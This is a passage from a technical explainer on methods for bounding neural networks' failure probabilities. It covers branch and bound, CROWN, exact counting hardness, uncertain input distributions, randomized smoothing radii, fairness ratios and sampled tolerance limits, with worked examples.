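Linear bound propagation preserves the link to the inputs by placing each neuron between two linear functions instead of two numbers. If z is never negative, or never positive, ReLU is already linear and needs no approximation. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU curve lies on or above it:

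ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (z1 + 1)/2 + (z2 + 1)/2 = 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1,

because z1 and z2 cancel. For the lower limit, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve, and α = 0 gives y ≥ 0. The range is now 0 to 1, which is exact. Larger networks are seldom so convenient, because the straight lines leave some slack at every neuron whose input can have either sign, and the slack builds up from layer to layer. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, is the one that most of the tools below rely on.

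Smaller cells also give tighter ranges. Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this for the whole square, since its range goes up to 2. But if x1 lies between 0 and 0.5, z1 is at most 0.5 and z2 at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half of the square gives the same limit by symmetry, so one cut is enough to prove the property. Branch and bound generalizes this by computing a range for each cell and cutting the cell again whenever the range does not settle the question.

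### From output ranges to bounds on p

To bound a probability, the analyst sorts the cells into those that certainly fail, those that are certainly safe and those that remain undecided. Then

lower bound = total probability of the failing cells,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the safe cells,

and the width is the total probability of the undecided cells.

The toy network from the first section computes y = x1 + x2 − 0.2 on the unit square and fails when y is below 0, so p is 0.02. Dividing the square into cells with sides of 0.1 gives 100 cells, each with probability 0.01. In the corner cell, where both inputs are at most 0.1, y runs from −0.2 to 0. It equals 0 only at a single point, which has probability 0, so the cell counts as failing. In the two cells next to it, y runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so they are undecided. In the other 97 cells, y is never negative. The lower bound on p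 is therefore 0.01, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03.

| Side of each cell | Failing cells | Undecided cells | Bounds on p | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 4 | 0.015 to 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.025 | 28 | 8 | 0.0175 to 0.0225 | 0.005 |

With 20 failures in 1,000 random samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031. This interval is slightly narrower than the bounds from the coarsest grid, which take 100 range computations, and nearly twice as wide as the bounds from the middle grid, which take 400. Unlike the confidence interval, the grid bounds always contain p.

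A full grid wastes most of its cells on the part of the square that is obviously safe. Branch and bound starts with the whole square and halves only undecided cells. The first cut, at x1 = 0.5, proves that the right half is safe, so p is at most 0.5. If the method always cuts the most probable undecided cell by halving its longer side, the upper bound falls to 0.0625 after four cuts and 0.047 after seven. After 15 cuts, the lower bound is 0.012 and the upper bound is 0.039. These bounds are less neat than those from the grids because the halving points do not line up with the edge of the failure region.

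Rare failures are much less of a problem for this method than for sampling. If the constant in the toy network is 0.0002 instead of 0.2, p is 2 × 10⁻⁸. After each of the first 24 cuts, the method proves that half of the remaining cell is safe. This leaves a square with sides of about 0.00024 and an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁸, after 49 range computations. Plain sampling would need about 50 million draws without a failure to establish the same bound at 95% confidence. The method also cannot miss a pocket of failures, because it never marks a cell that contains one as safe. The counting argument in the previous section does not apply here, because it covers methods that use only a network's outputs, and bound propagation uses the weights.

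### Why the number of inputs matters

The undecided cells lie along the boundary between failing and safe inputs. With two inputs, the boundary is a line, and halving the side of the cells doubles the number it crosses. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface, and the number quadruples. With d inputs, halving the side multiplies the number of undecided cells by 2^(d − 1) and halves the width of the bounds.

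For a confidence interval, halving the width takes four times as many samples whatever the number of inputs. By this count, hard bounds tighten faster than confidence intervals for two inputs, at the same rate for three, and more slowly beyond that:

| Inputs | Factor in cells for half the width | Factor in samples for half the width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 256 | 4 |

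These factors apply when the boundary depends on every input. If some inputs barely affect the output, a good algorithm seldom cuts along them. But for an image with 784 pixels, cutting every pixel's range in half once produces about 10²³⁶ cells, and no order of cuts makes that manageable if most pixels affect the output.

### The algorithm of Boetius, Leue and Sutter

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the published version of their 2024 paper, turn this idea into a general tool, PV. It bounds a probability as follows:

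1. Begin with a single cell, the whole input region, and with bounds of 0 and 1.
2. Pick a batch of undecided cells, taking those with the highest probability.
3. Compute an output range for each cell in the batch with CROWN.
4. Add the probability of the failing cells to the lower bound, and subtract that of the safe cells from the upper bound.
5. Cut each remaining cell in the batch in two along one input, and go back to step 2.

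If an input has no limits, the tool cuts its range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded part has too little probability to be worth cutting again. For a categorical input such as a person's sex, the tool puts one category in one new cell and the rest in the other.

The tool also needs a rule for choosing which input to cut. Cutting the longest side of the cell is easy to analyse, but Boetius and colleagues got better results by trying a cut along each input, estimating the new output ranges with fast interval arithmetic, and choosing the most promising cut.

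The bounds are sound because the lower bound includes only cells that provably fail and the upper bound excludes only cells that are provably safe. Since p lies between them after every round, an analyst can stop whenever they are close enough together, without the corrections that repeated looks at a confidence interval require. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and a later section deals with rounding errors.

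Completeness, the guarantee of an answer in finite time, requires more conditions. Output ranges must shrink to a point as cells do, and the algorithm must eventually process every cell with positive probability and keep splitting along every input dimension. The problem itself must also meet two conditions. First, p must not equal the threshold in the requirement. On the toy network p is exactly 0.02, so if the requirement is p ≤ 0.02, the bounds close in on 0.02 from both sides but never show whether the requirement holds. Second, the output must have zero probability of lying exactly on the limit in the specification. Otherwise a range that is even slightly too wide could leave a whole region undecided, however small the cells become. Boetius and colleagues consider these two conditions mild, since a tiny change to the requirement makes them hold.

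The completeness proof does not cover the configuration the researchers tested. The proof assumes that the tool cuts the longest side at least at every k-th level of cuts, but the experiments used trial cuts throughout, which the researchers acknowledge do not satisfy the theorem. They report that a mixture of both rules performs about as well. The gap seems harmless in practice, and it does not affect the bounds' validity.

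The tool also needs a formula for the probability of each cell. One exists when the inputs are independent and follow standard distributions, when their joint distribution is a mixture of such distributions, or when a Bayesian network describes how they depend on one another. No such formula exists for correlated Gaussian inputs, so the analyst adds a linear layer in front of the network to convert independent Gaussians into correlated ones. If the input region is not a box, the tool can bound both the probability that an input lies in the region and causes a failure and the probability that it lies in the region, then divide the first by the second.

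PV took a mean of 21 seconds per problem on a robustness case study built on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks. The May 2024 version gives 18 seconds. SpaceScanner, an earlier sound tool, took 33 minutes, according to the team that built it, which did not publish its code. That team used a more powerful computer, while PV ran on an ordinary desktop without a graphics processor, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

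PV was faster than FairSquare, an older tool for fairness questions (which compare two probabilities, as the next section explains). On the problems that both solved, PV's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44. Those networks had two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons, so Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark from census data, with one to eight inputs and up to 10,000 neurons in a hidden layer. PV solved seven of its eight problems within an hour. It can therefore handle 10,000 neurons when a network has few inputs, but even the hardest problems in this benchmark have only a hundredth as many inputs as a small image.

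### Cutting along the boundary

Halving a cell at its midpoint doesn't account for where the boundary runs, as the 15 cuts on the toy network showed. Li and colleagues use random samples to place the cuts. Their method runs the network on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs from the most probable undecided cell and keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the limit. It then fits a regression tree, a simple model that divides a box by one input at a time so that outputs within each part are similar. The parts become the new cells, or "probabilistic hulls", and CROWN checks each one.

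The samples affect only where the cuts go. A cell counts as failing or safe only if that has been proved, so an unlucky sample can widen the bounds but cannot make them wrong.

Li and colleagues tested their method on nine of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and on two controllers for landing a rocket. The ACAS Xu networks each have 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons, and the controllers have 9 inputs and 5 layers of 20 neurons. All inputs were Gaussian. Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, a tool that tracks how sets of inputs move through a ReLU network. The table gives the narrowest and widest bounds that their method reached on each benchmark.

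| Network and property | Width, hulls | Time, hulls | Width, ProbStar | Time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 0.015 | 47 s | 0.063 | 316 s |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | 0.076 | 386 s | 0.086 | 465 s |
| Rocket 1, left tilt | 0.079 | 13 s | 0.357 | 117 s |
| Rocket 0, right tilt | 0.652 | 34 s | 0.715 | 141 s |

The new method was timed on a graphics processor and ProbStar on an ordinary one, because ProbStar cannot use a graphics processor. Without parallel computing, the new method still took less than half as long as ProbStar on every ACAS Xu network. The narrowest result slightly overstates the method's performance, because the researchers tuned their settings on network 1-6 by trying 250 combinations for the same property.

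Hard bounds from different tools can be combined without adding any chance of error. For network 1-6, the hull method gives only an upper bound on p, 0.0153, while ProbStar gives a lower bound of 0.0028 and an upper bound of 0.0663. If both sets of bounds are valid for the same input distribution, p lies between 0.0028 and 0.0153. Combining two 95% confidence intervals in this way would raise the permitted chance of error to as much as 10%.

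These widths are large for a safety analysis. The algorithm as written stops when the undecided cells have a small total probability, but the experiments stopped when each undecided cell had a probability no higher than a set level, 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu. A width of 0.076 therefore means that at least 7,600 undecided cells remained. For network 1-6, 10,000 random tests would give a 95% interval no more than about 0.005 wide, a third of the width of the proved bounds. A network with 300 neurons processes that many inputs almost instantly.

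The rocket controllers have a third as many neurons as the ACAS Xu networks, yet one set of bounds covers almost two-thirds of the range from 0 to 1. The extra inputs are probably part of the reason, and so is the stopping level, which is a hundred times higher. Li and colleagues say that in the worst case their method still suffers from the growth in the number of cells as the dimension increases.

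Li and colleagues also ran basic branch and bound, always halving the longest side, and it exceeded the two-hour limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks. PV's time of 21 seconds above is consistent with this, because PV has a better rule for choosing cuts and was run to settle a specific question, whereas they required every undecided cell to be tiny. Their table gives no bounds for the runs that timed out, although branch and bound has valid bounds whenever it is stopped. They did report such bounds in a further test on networks with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. On network 1-6, the bounds from basic branch and bound were 0.060 apart after 30 minutes, compared with 0.018 after 264 seconds for the hull method.

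### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

A ReLU network is linear wherever each neuron's input stays on one side of zero. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses this to split on neurons instead of cutting up the input space. The algorithm picks a neuron whose input z can have either sign and creates one branch for z < 0 and another for z ≥ 0. That neuron is exactly linear in each branch, so the linear bounds for the whole network become tighter.

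A branch is now a set of linear inequalities instead of a box. For each branch, the algorithm bounds the probability that an input belongs to the branch and meets the specification, then adds these bounds over all branches. Once every neuron in a branch has a fixed sign, the lower and upper bounds for that branch are equal. The process must end because a network has finitely many neurons, although n neurons could in principle produce 2ⁿ branches.

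The method has two rules for choosing which neuron to split. The first works through the layers in order and did better on fully connected networks. The second estimates how much each split would tighten the output range. It did better on convolutional networks, a common design for images, where it sometimes needed a hundredth as many splits.

The experiments added Gaussian noise to an input and tested whether the network still scored the right answer above a given wrong one with probability at least 0.95, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.05 for p. The table gives the share of problems each method settled within 120 seconds and the average time. The figures for *BaB-prob* use the better of its two rules.

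| Networks | Inputs | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92%, 15 s | 48%, 64 s |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 42%, 74 s | 99.8%, 1 s |
| Handwritten digits, 6 layers of 256 | 784 | 23%, 92 s | 100%, 6 s |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 65 s |
| Small photographs, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 43%, 68 s | 100%, 7 s |
| Small photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0%, 120 s | 33%, 85 s |

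Splitting inputs works better than splitting neurons only when the network has few inputs. The image tests used only slight noise, which leaves many neurons with a fixed sign from the start. PROVEN, a 2019 method that computes linear bounds once and never splits, settled 70% of the problems for a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons in 0.02 seconds.

The paper reports no interval widths, because the algorithm stops as soon as its bounds lie on one side of the threshold. For example, a lower bound of 0.951 on the probability of a correct answer would be enough for it to stop. An engineer with a threshold of 0.001 would need far tighter bounds, and the experiments do not show how long computing them would take.

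The theory of *BaB-prob* is sound, but its experimental results are not hard bounds. Computing the exact probability that many linear inequalities hold is slow in high dimensions, so the researchers estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. They calculate that confidence in the final answer was above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the problems solved. When the confidence was lower, the program continued until it reached that level or ran out of time, but the calculation does not correct for these repeated checks. By the union bound, a run with 100 checks could be wrong with probability up to 1%, not 0.01%. The answers are still very likely right, but they should be classed with those of the probably sound methods.

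The method also needs a bounded input region, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the researchers scaled the noise to put 99.7% of its probability inside the region. For an unbounded Gaussian, the remaining 0.3% has to count as undecided. That hardly matters at a threshold of 0.05, but the analyst could not prove that p is below 0.001 without choosing a larger region.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) tightens linear bounds by a probabilistic method, so its answers to yes-or-no questions hold with at least 99% confidence rather than certainty. Giving up certainty lets the method certify input changes up to 3.31 times as large as related methods can, and answer some competition problems on which leading formal verifiers fail.

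### Exact counting is hard

Better cutting or splitting is unlikely to make exact answers fast to compute for every network, because a network can encode any logical formula. If the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a computes "not a", and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". Layers of such neurons can evaluate the whole formula. Suppose the network takes n random bits as input and fails exactly when the formula is true. Then p × 2ⁿ is the number of inputs that make the formula true, so computing p exactly is at least as hard as counting those inputs.

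Counting problems of this kind belong to the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). They concern how many solutions exist, whereas problems in the better-known class NP concern whether any solution exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in all cases. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proved that computing the exact failure rate under uniform inputs is #P-hard, and Boetius and colleagues point out that the general problem must be as well. They add that this does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. The proof concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be far easier to analyze than one built to encode a puzzle.

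The difficulty also depends on the kind of error the analyst can accept. Sampling can quickly estimate p to within an absolute error of 0.01 for any network. Guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed percentage of p is much harder, because it requires distinguishing p = 0 from p = 1/2ⁿ, which means determining whether the formula has any solution.

NPAQ, the tool that Baluta, Shen and colleagues published in 2019, provides this relative kind of guarantee. It works on binarised networks, in which the weights and the outputs of hidden neurons take only two values. NPAQ translates the network and the specification into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the failing inputs, and passes it to an approximate counter. If N is the true count, the estimate N̂ satisfies

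P(N/(1 + ε) ≤ N̂ ≤ (1 + ε)N) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses ε and δ. With ε = 0.8, for example, an estimated failure probability of 0.018 means that p lies between 0.010 and 0.032, with confidence 1 − δ.

The counter divides the inputs at random and counts the failures in one small part. It selects that part with parity conditions, each of which requires the sum of some randomly chosen input bits to have a given parity, even or odd. Each condition removes about half of the remaining inputs. Suppose a network has 20 input bits, and so 1,048,576 possible inputs. Ten conditions leave about one input in 1,024. If a logic solver then finds exactly 21 failing inputs among those left, the estimate is 21 × 1,024 = 21,504 failures, or a p of about 0.0205. Repeating this with new conditions and taking the median makes a large error unlikely.

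A solver searches for failing inputs directly, so it can find failures that random sampling would rarely hit. If 1,000 of the roughly one trillion 40-bit inputs fail, p is about 10⁻⁹, and plain sampling would typically need about a billion draws to see one failure. The solver may find all 1,000 quickly or take impractically long, and it is hard to predict which. As with sampling, the result is an interval with a stated confidence, but its relative width does not depend on how rare the failures are.

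### When the input distribution is uncertain

Every bound so far takes the input distribution as given. But an engineer may know only that a sensor reading has a probability between 8% and 12% of falling in some range, and may not know how two readings depend on each other. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) derives bounds on p that hold for every distribution consistent with such partial knowledge.

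They describe each input by an interval belief structure, a list of ranges with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each. For the toy network, suppose the engineer knows this about both inputs:

| Range of the input | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

At least one distribution fits the list if the lower limits add up to at most 1 and the upper limits add up to at least 1. Here the sums are 0.92 and 1.08.

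The network certainly fails in the cell where both inputs are below 0.1, and it can also fail in the two cells next to it. If the inputs are independent, the first cell has a probability of at least 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and each of the three has a probability of at most 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144, so p is between 0.0064 and 0.0432. When the engineer knew that the inputs were uniform, cells of the same size gave bounds of 0.01 and 0.03.

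Uncertainty about the dependence between inputs widens the bounds far more. Suppose the engineer knows that each input is exactly uniform but knows nothing about how the two are related. If low values of one input always come with high values of the other, the network never fails. If every value of x1 below 0.2 comes with a value of x2 just under 0.2 − x1, the network fails almost 20% of the time. The failure probability could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, and more computation would not narrow that range.

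To express partial knowledge of dependence, the researchers use copulas. A copula C(u, v) gives the probability that one input is among its lowest fraction u of values while the other is among its lowest fraction v. For independent inputs it is simply uv. If a cell covers the fractions from a1 to b1 of one input and from a2 to b2 of the other, its probability is

C(b1, b2) − C(a1, b2) − C(b1, a2) + C(a1, a2).

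An imprecise copula has a lower and an upper limit on C instead of a single function. The method finds the lowest possible probability of a cell by using the lower limit in the terms with a plus sign and the upper limit in the terms with a minus sign. It swaps the two limits to find the highest possible probability.

The fractions are also uncertain, so the method uses the smallest possible rectangle for the lower bound and the largest for the upper. This is safe but loses some precision. In the example with independent inputs, the range from 0.1 to 0.2 might begin at a fraction as low as 0.08 and end at one as high as 0.24. The method therefore uses 0.16 as the range's maximum probability, although the table limits it to 0.12, which raises the upper bound on p from 0.043 to 0.053.

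In a deeper network, the method repeats these steps at each layer. It combines the ranges of all the inputs to a neuron by interval arithmetic, bounds the probability of each combination, and applies the activation function to the results. Neurons in the same layer depend on one another because they share inputs, so the method must also construct a new imprecise copula for the next layer. The number of combinations grows quickly. A neuron with 5 inputs, each with 10 ranges, has 100,000 combinations. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues list only mathematical contributions, with no software or experiments, so it is unclear how wide the bounds would be, or how long they would take to compute, for a network the size of ACAS Xu.

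## Carrying an interval into a verification result

An engineer usually wants an interval for p to work out something else, such as how far an image can change before a classifier's answer might change, or whether a hiring model treats two groups alike. The rule for testing p against a threshold extends to all these results. The verdict is "satisfied" if the requirement holds for every value in the interval, "violated" if it fails for every value, and "undecided" otherwise. Some tools use "unknown" or "inconclusive" instead of "undecided".

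For example, with 3 failures in 10,000 draws, the 95% interval runs from 0.006% to 0.088%. The verdict is "satisfied" if p must be at most 0.1%, but "undecided" if p must be at most 0.05%, even though the point estimate of 0.03% is below that limit.

If the interval contains the true p, then whatever holds for every value in the interval also holds for p. The verdict can therefore be wrong only when the interval does not contain p.

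### A certified radius

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. The engineer adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every pixel, to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and takes the answer with the most votes. Let A be the most likely answer and p_A its probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above 1/2, A remains the most likely answer after any change to the image smaller than

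R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. R is called the certified radius.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary between answer A and everything else. If noisy copies of the image land on A's side with probability p_A, the image is σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image that far towards the boundary leaves A with only half of the votes. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, A's share of the votes falls no faster for any other classifier with the same p_A.

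A failure here is a noisy copy that the network classifies differently, so p = 1 − p_A. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues replace it with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound. If the bound is below 1/2, their program abstains, which is equivalent to returning "undecided". The table uses the standard setting of 100,000 draws and α = 0.001.

| Votes for A | Radius from the point estimate | Radius from the lower bound |
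|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.01σ | Abstains |
| 60,000 | 0.25σ | 0.24σ |
| 99,000 | 2.33σ | 2.29σ |
| 99,990 | 3.72σ | 3.49σ |
| 100,000 | Infinite | 3.81σ |

With 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound on p_A is 0.10 percentage points below the estimate, and using it reduces the radius by less than 2%. With unanimous votes, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%. That is only 0.007 percentage points below the estimate, but using it reduces the radius from infinity to 3.81σ. Because Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as the probability approaches 1, a very narrow interval for p_A can still leave the radius very uncertain.

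Voráček blames this cap for the sharp drop at the end of many robustness curves, which show the share of images certified at each radius. Ten times as many draws would raise the cap only to 4.35σ. Voráček's randomised interval, described earlier, raises the cap to 3.84σ when the random number W is 0.5.

According to *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), the radius grows if the classifier is less sensitive to noise, if the analyst takes more draws, or if the analyst accepts a lower confidence level. Only the first improves the classifier. If 990 of 1,000 votes are for A, the certified radius is 1.98σ, compared with 2.29σ for the same share of 100,000 votes. Published radii are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same number of draws and the same α.

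The draws take a lot of compute. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 100,000 draws each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates those predictions once.

Cohen and colleagues first guess which answer is A, then bound its probability from fresh draws. Without fresh draws, the guarantee can fail. Suppose two answers each have a probability of exactly 1/2, and the program bounds whichever gets more votes in a single sample. A sample that favors either answer strongly enough then produces a false certificate, so the chance of a false certificate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

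### A ratio of two probabilities

Boetius and colleagues also use their tool PV to check fairness requirements such as

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ 0.8,

where "yes" might be a decision to hire. Suppose an analyst draws 2,400 random applicants from each group and finds "yes" rates of 40% and 50%. The ratio of the estimates is 0.8, just enough. But the 95% intervals run from 0.38 to 0.42 and from 0.48 to 0.52, so the ratio could be as low as 0.38/0.52 = 0.73 or as high as 0.42/0.48 = 0.875. The verdict is "undecided".

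A somewhat fairer model might get the same verdict. With rates of 43% and 50%, the ratio of the estimates is 0.86, but intervals of the same width allow a ratio as low as 0.41/0.52 = 0.79. Four times as many draws would halve the widths. The lowest possible ratio would then be 0.42/0.51 = 0.82, and the verdict would be "satisfied".

PV works with four probabilities, because each of the two conditional probabilities is a ratio of two others, such as P(yes and disadvantaged) / P(disadvantaged). It bounds all four by branch and bound, combines the bounds by interval arithmetic, and refines them until the interval for the ratio of the two conditional probabilities lies entirely on one side of 0.8. The verdict is certain because the bounds on all four probabilities hold with certainty.

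With two 95% confidence intervals, by contrast, the chance that at least one is wrong can be up to 10%. The Bonferroni correction limits each of k intervals to an error chance of α/k. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is then at most α, even if the samples are not independent. In the example, each interval needs 97.5% confidence, which widens the range of the ratio to between 0.72 and 0.89.

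The width of an interval grows slowly as α shrinks, so the correction widens each interval only modestly. For 95% joint confidence in 100 intervals, each must be about 1.8 times as wide as a single 95% interval. For 1,000 intervals, the factor is 2.1.

The larger loss comes from combining opposite ends of the intervals, since the two rates are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at once. An analyst can instead compute an interval for the ratio directly, treating its logarithm as normally distributed. For the same data, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.85. It is less than two-thirds as wide as the Bonferroni range, but its coverage is approximate. The verdict is still "undecided".

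Bounding two probabilities can also produce a certified radius where a single bound would not. If p_B is the probability of the runner-up answer, the general formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the simpler formula above. Suppose 100,000 votes split 48%, 30% and 22% among three answers. The simpler method abstains because p_A is below 1/2. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) divides α between a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. For these votes, splitting α = 0.001 equally gives bounds of 47.5% and 30.5% and a certified radius of 0.22σ. The union bound holds even when the probabilities depend on each other, although *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) advises extra caution here because of that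 dependence.

A test set of many images raises the same problem. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) notes that the standard setting has a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image. A set of 50,000 images could therefore have 50 false certificates on average. For 99.9% confidence that all 50,000 results are right, the engineer sets α to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for each image. The radius for 99,000 votes then drops only from 2.29σ to 2.26σ, and the cap from 3.81σ to 3.57σ.

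### Tolerance limits and safe regions

An engineer may also want to know which parts of the input region are safe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues built ε-ProVe, a tool that lists such parts (*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, 2023). It relies on a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks about tolerance limits. A lower tolerance limit is a value computed from a sample such that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population equals or exceeds it.

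Suppose an engineer runs a network on n random inputs and records the lowest output. Let q be the value that separates the lowest 1 − R share of all possible outputs from the rest. The lowest recorded output is above q only if all n outputs are, which happens with probability Rⁿ. So with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of all inputs give an output no lower than the lowest one recorded.

If outputs of 0 or more are safe and all n outputs are safe, then at most a share 1 − R of the inputs is unsafe. This is equivalent to the upper bound for a test without failures, since setting Rⁿ = α gives 1 − R = 1 − α^(1/n).

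ε-ProVe applies the test to one region after another:

1. Start with the whole input region, and draw 3,500 inputs uniformly from it.
2. If every output is safe, list the region as safe.
3. If every output is unsafe, discard the region.
4. Otherwise, cut the region in two and test each part in the same way, up to a depth of 18 cuts.

The researchers set R to 99.5% and aimed for 99.9% confidence that no listed region is more than 0.5% unsafe. A region that exceeds this limit passes step 2 with probability at most 0.995^3,500, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

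For ACAS Xu network 2-1, the tool listed 2,462 regions in 27 seconds, and the paper gives a safe rate of 97.47%. This rate is the combined size of the listed regions, each of which may be up to 0.5% unsafe. The guaranteed safe share is therefore 0.995 × 97.47%, or 96.98%. For uniform inputs, this gives an upper bound on p of 3.02%, rather than the 2.53% obtained by subtracting the safe rate from 100%.

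For network 3-3, the tool listed the entire input region, and the paper gives a safe rate of 100%, although the samples guarantee only 99.5%. The researchers then ran VeriNet, a formal verifier, and confirmed that the network has no failures.

They also counted the violations in each of the 252 regions listed for a small network with two inputs. Only two regions contained any, and the higher of the two violation rates was 0.0488%. They compare this with a limit of 0.05%, but R = 99.5% allows 0.5%, so the listed regions were much safer than the guarantee requires.

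The result for network 2-1 is weak as a bound on p alone. One million plain random draws took 0.6 seconds and gave a safe rate of 99.25%, with a 99.9% lower confidence bound of 99.22%. But ε-ProVe also locates the safe regions, so an engineer can see where the network may need retraining.

The safe rate also depends heavily on how the tool searches. When the researchers chose at random which input to cut, the safe rate for the same network was only 78% or 83%, depending on where they cut it. A low safe rate may therefore be due to a poor search rather than a dangerous network.

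Hard bounds are sometimes both tighter and faster to compute than statistical ones. Network 4-3 has an exact violation rate of 1.43%. Boetius and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 3.61% from ε-ProVe in 65 seconds, and a hard upper bound of 2.92% from PV in 10 seconds. PV produced a tighter bound in less time in 13 of the 36 cases they compared.

### How many regions the correction must cover

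If m regions each meet the limit with probability 1 − Rⁿ, independently, then all of them meet it with probability (1 − Rⁿ)^m. Marzari and colleagues take m to be the number of regions the tool lists. For a total confidence c, this gives

n ≥ log_R(1 − c^(1/m)).

That count is too low, because every unsafe region the tool tests can pass by luck. Suppose a tool tests 10,000 regions, each just over 0.5% unsafe, with 1,379 draws per region. That is enough for 99.9% confidence in a single region, but about 10 of the 10,000 will pass, and every region on the list will be a mistake. The formula requires 1,838 draws per region for a list of 10. Even with that many draws, the tool would wrongly list about one region on average.

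The correction should cover every region tested. A search with up to 18 successive cuts can test as many as 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 regions. By the union bound, the chance that at least one unsafe region passes could then reach 1.3%, which would lower the total confidence from 99.9% to 98.7%. The stated 99.9% still holds for any run that tests no more than about 41,600 regions, and many runs may test fewer.

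The remedy takes little extra sampling, since 4,006 draws per region instead of 3,500 would cover even the largest possible search. Marzari and colleagues mention the maximum possible number of cuts as one choice for m, which would nearly close the gap.

### Sampled ranges inside bound propagation

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) tighten linear bounds with PT-LiRPA, a probabilistic method that applies tolerance limits to the hidden neurons. It runs the network on random inputs and uses the lowest and highest values seen at each neuron as the range for that neuron's input. This range may be narrower than the true range, but never wider.

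The example network has two inputs and four hidden neurons, and its output lies between −33.0 and 18.9. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −56 to 32, CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and CROWN with sampled ranges gives −34.4 to 24.2.

The basic guarantee is that the final bounds hold for at least a share R of the inputs, with a stated confidence. The method divides the permitted share of exceptions, 1 − R, among the neurons, and adjusts the confidence for each neuron as ε-ProVe does for each region. A network judged "robust" can therefore still fail on up to a share 1 − R of the inputs. An engineer can reach the same conclusion more easily by testing the network's output on random inputs. For R = 99.9% and 99% confidence, 4,603 inputs without a failure are enough.

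The example uses 10,000 samples for these same values of R and the confidence level, but the researchers' formula requires about 24,000 per neuron for four neurons. Even that number is too low, because the formula is for a limit at one end, while a sampled range has two. The chance that a two-ended range covers less than a share R is

n Rⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1) Rⁿ,

not Rⁿ. For n = 1,000 and R = 99.5%, this is 4.0% instead of 0.7%.

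To make a claim about every input, the researchers add a margin to each end of the range. They estimate it with extreme value theory from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest values and e is the permitted chance of error, the new lower end is

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − e)^(−a) − 1).

The probability of a value within a small distance t of the true minimum is roughly proportional to t^a, so a describes how quickly values become rare near the minimum. In the example, the margins change the lower bound on the output from −34.4 to about −34.9, which is still much tighter than CROWN's −42.

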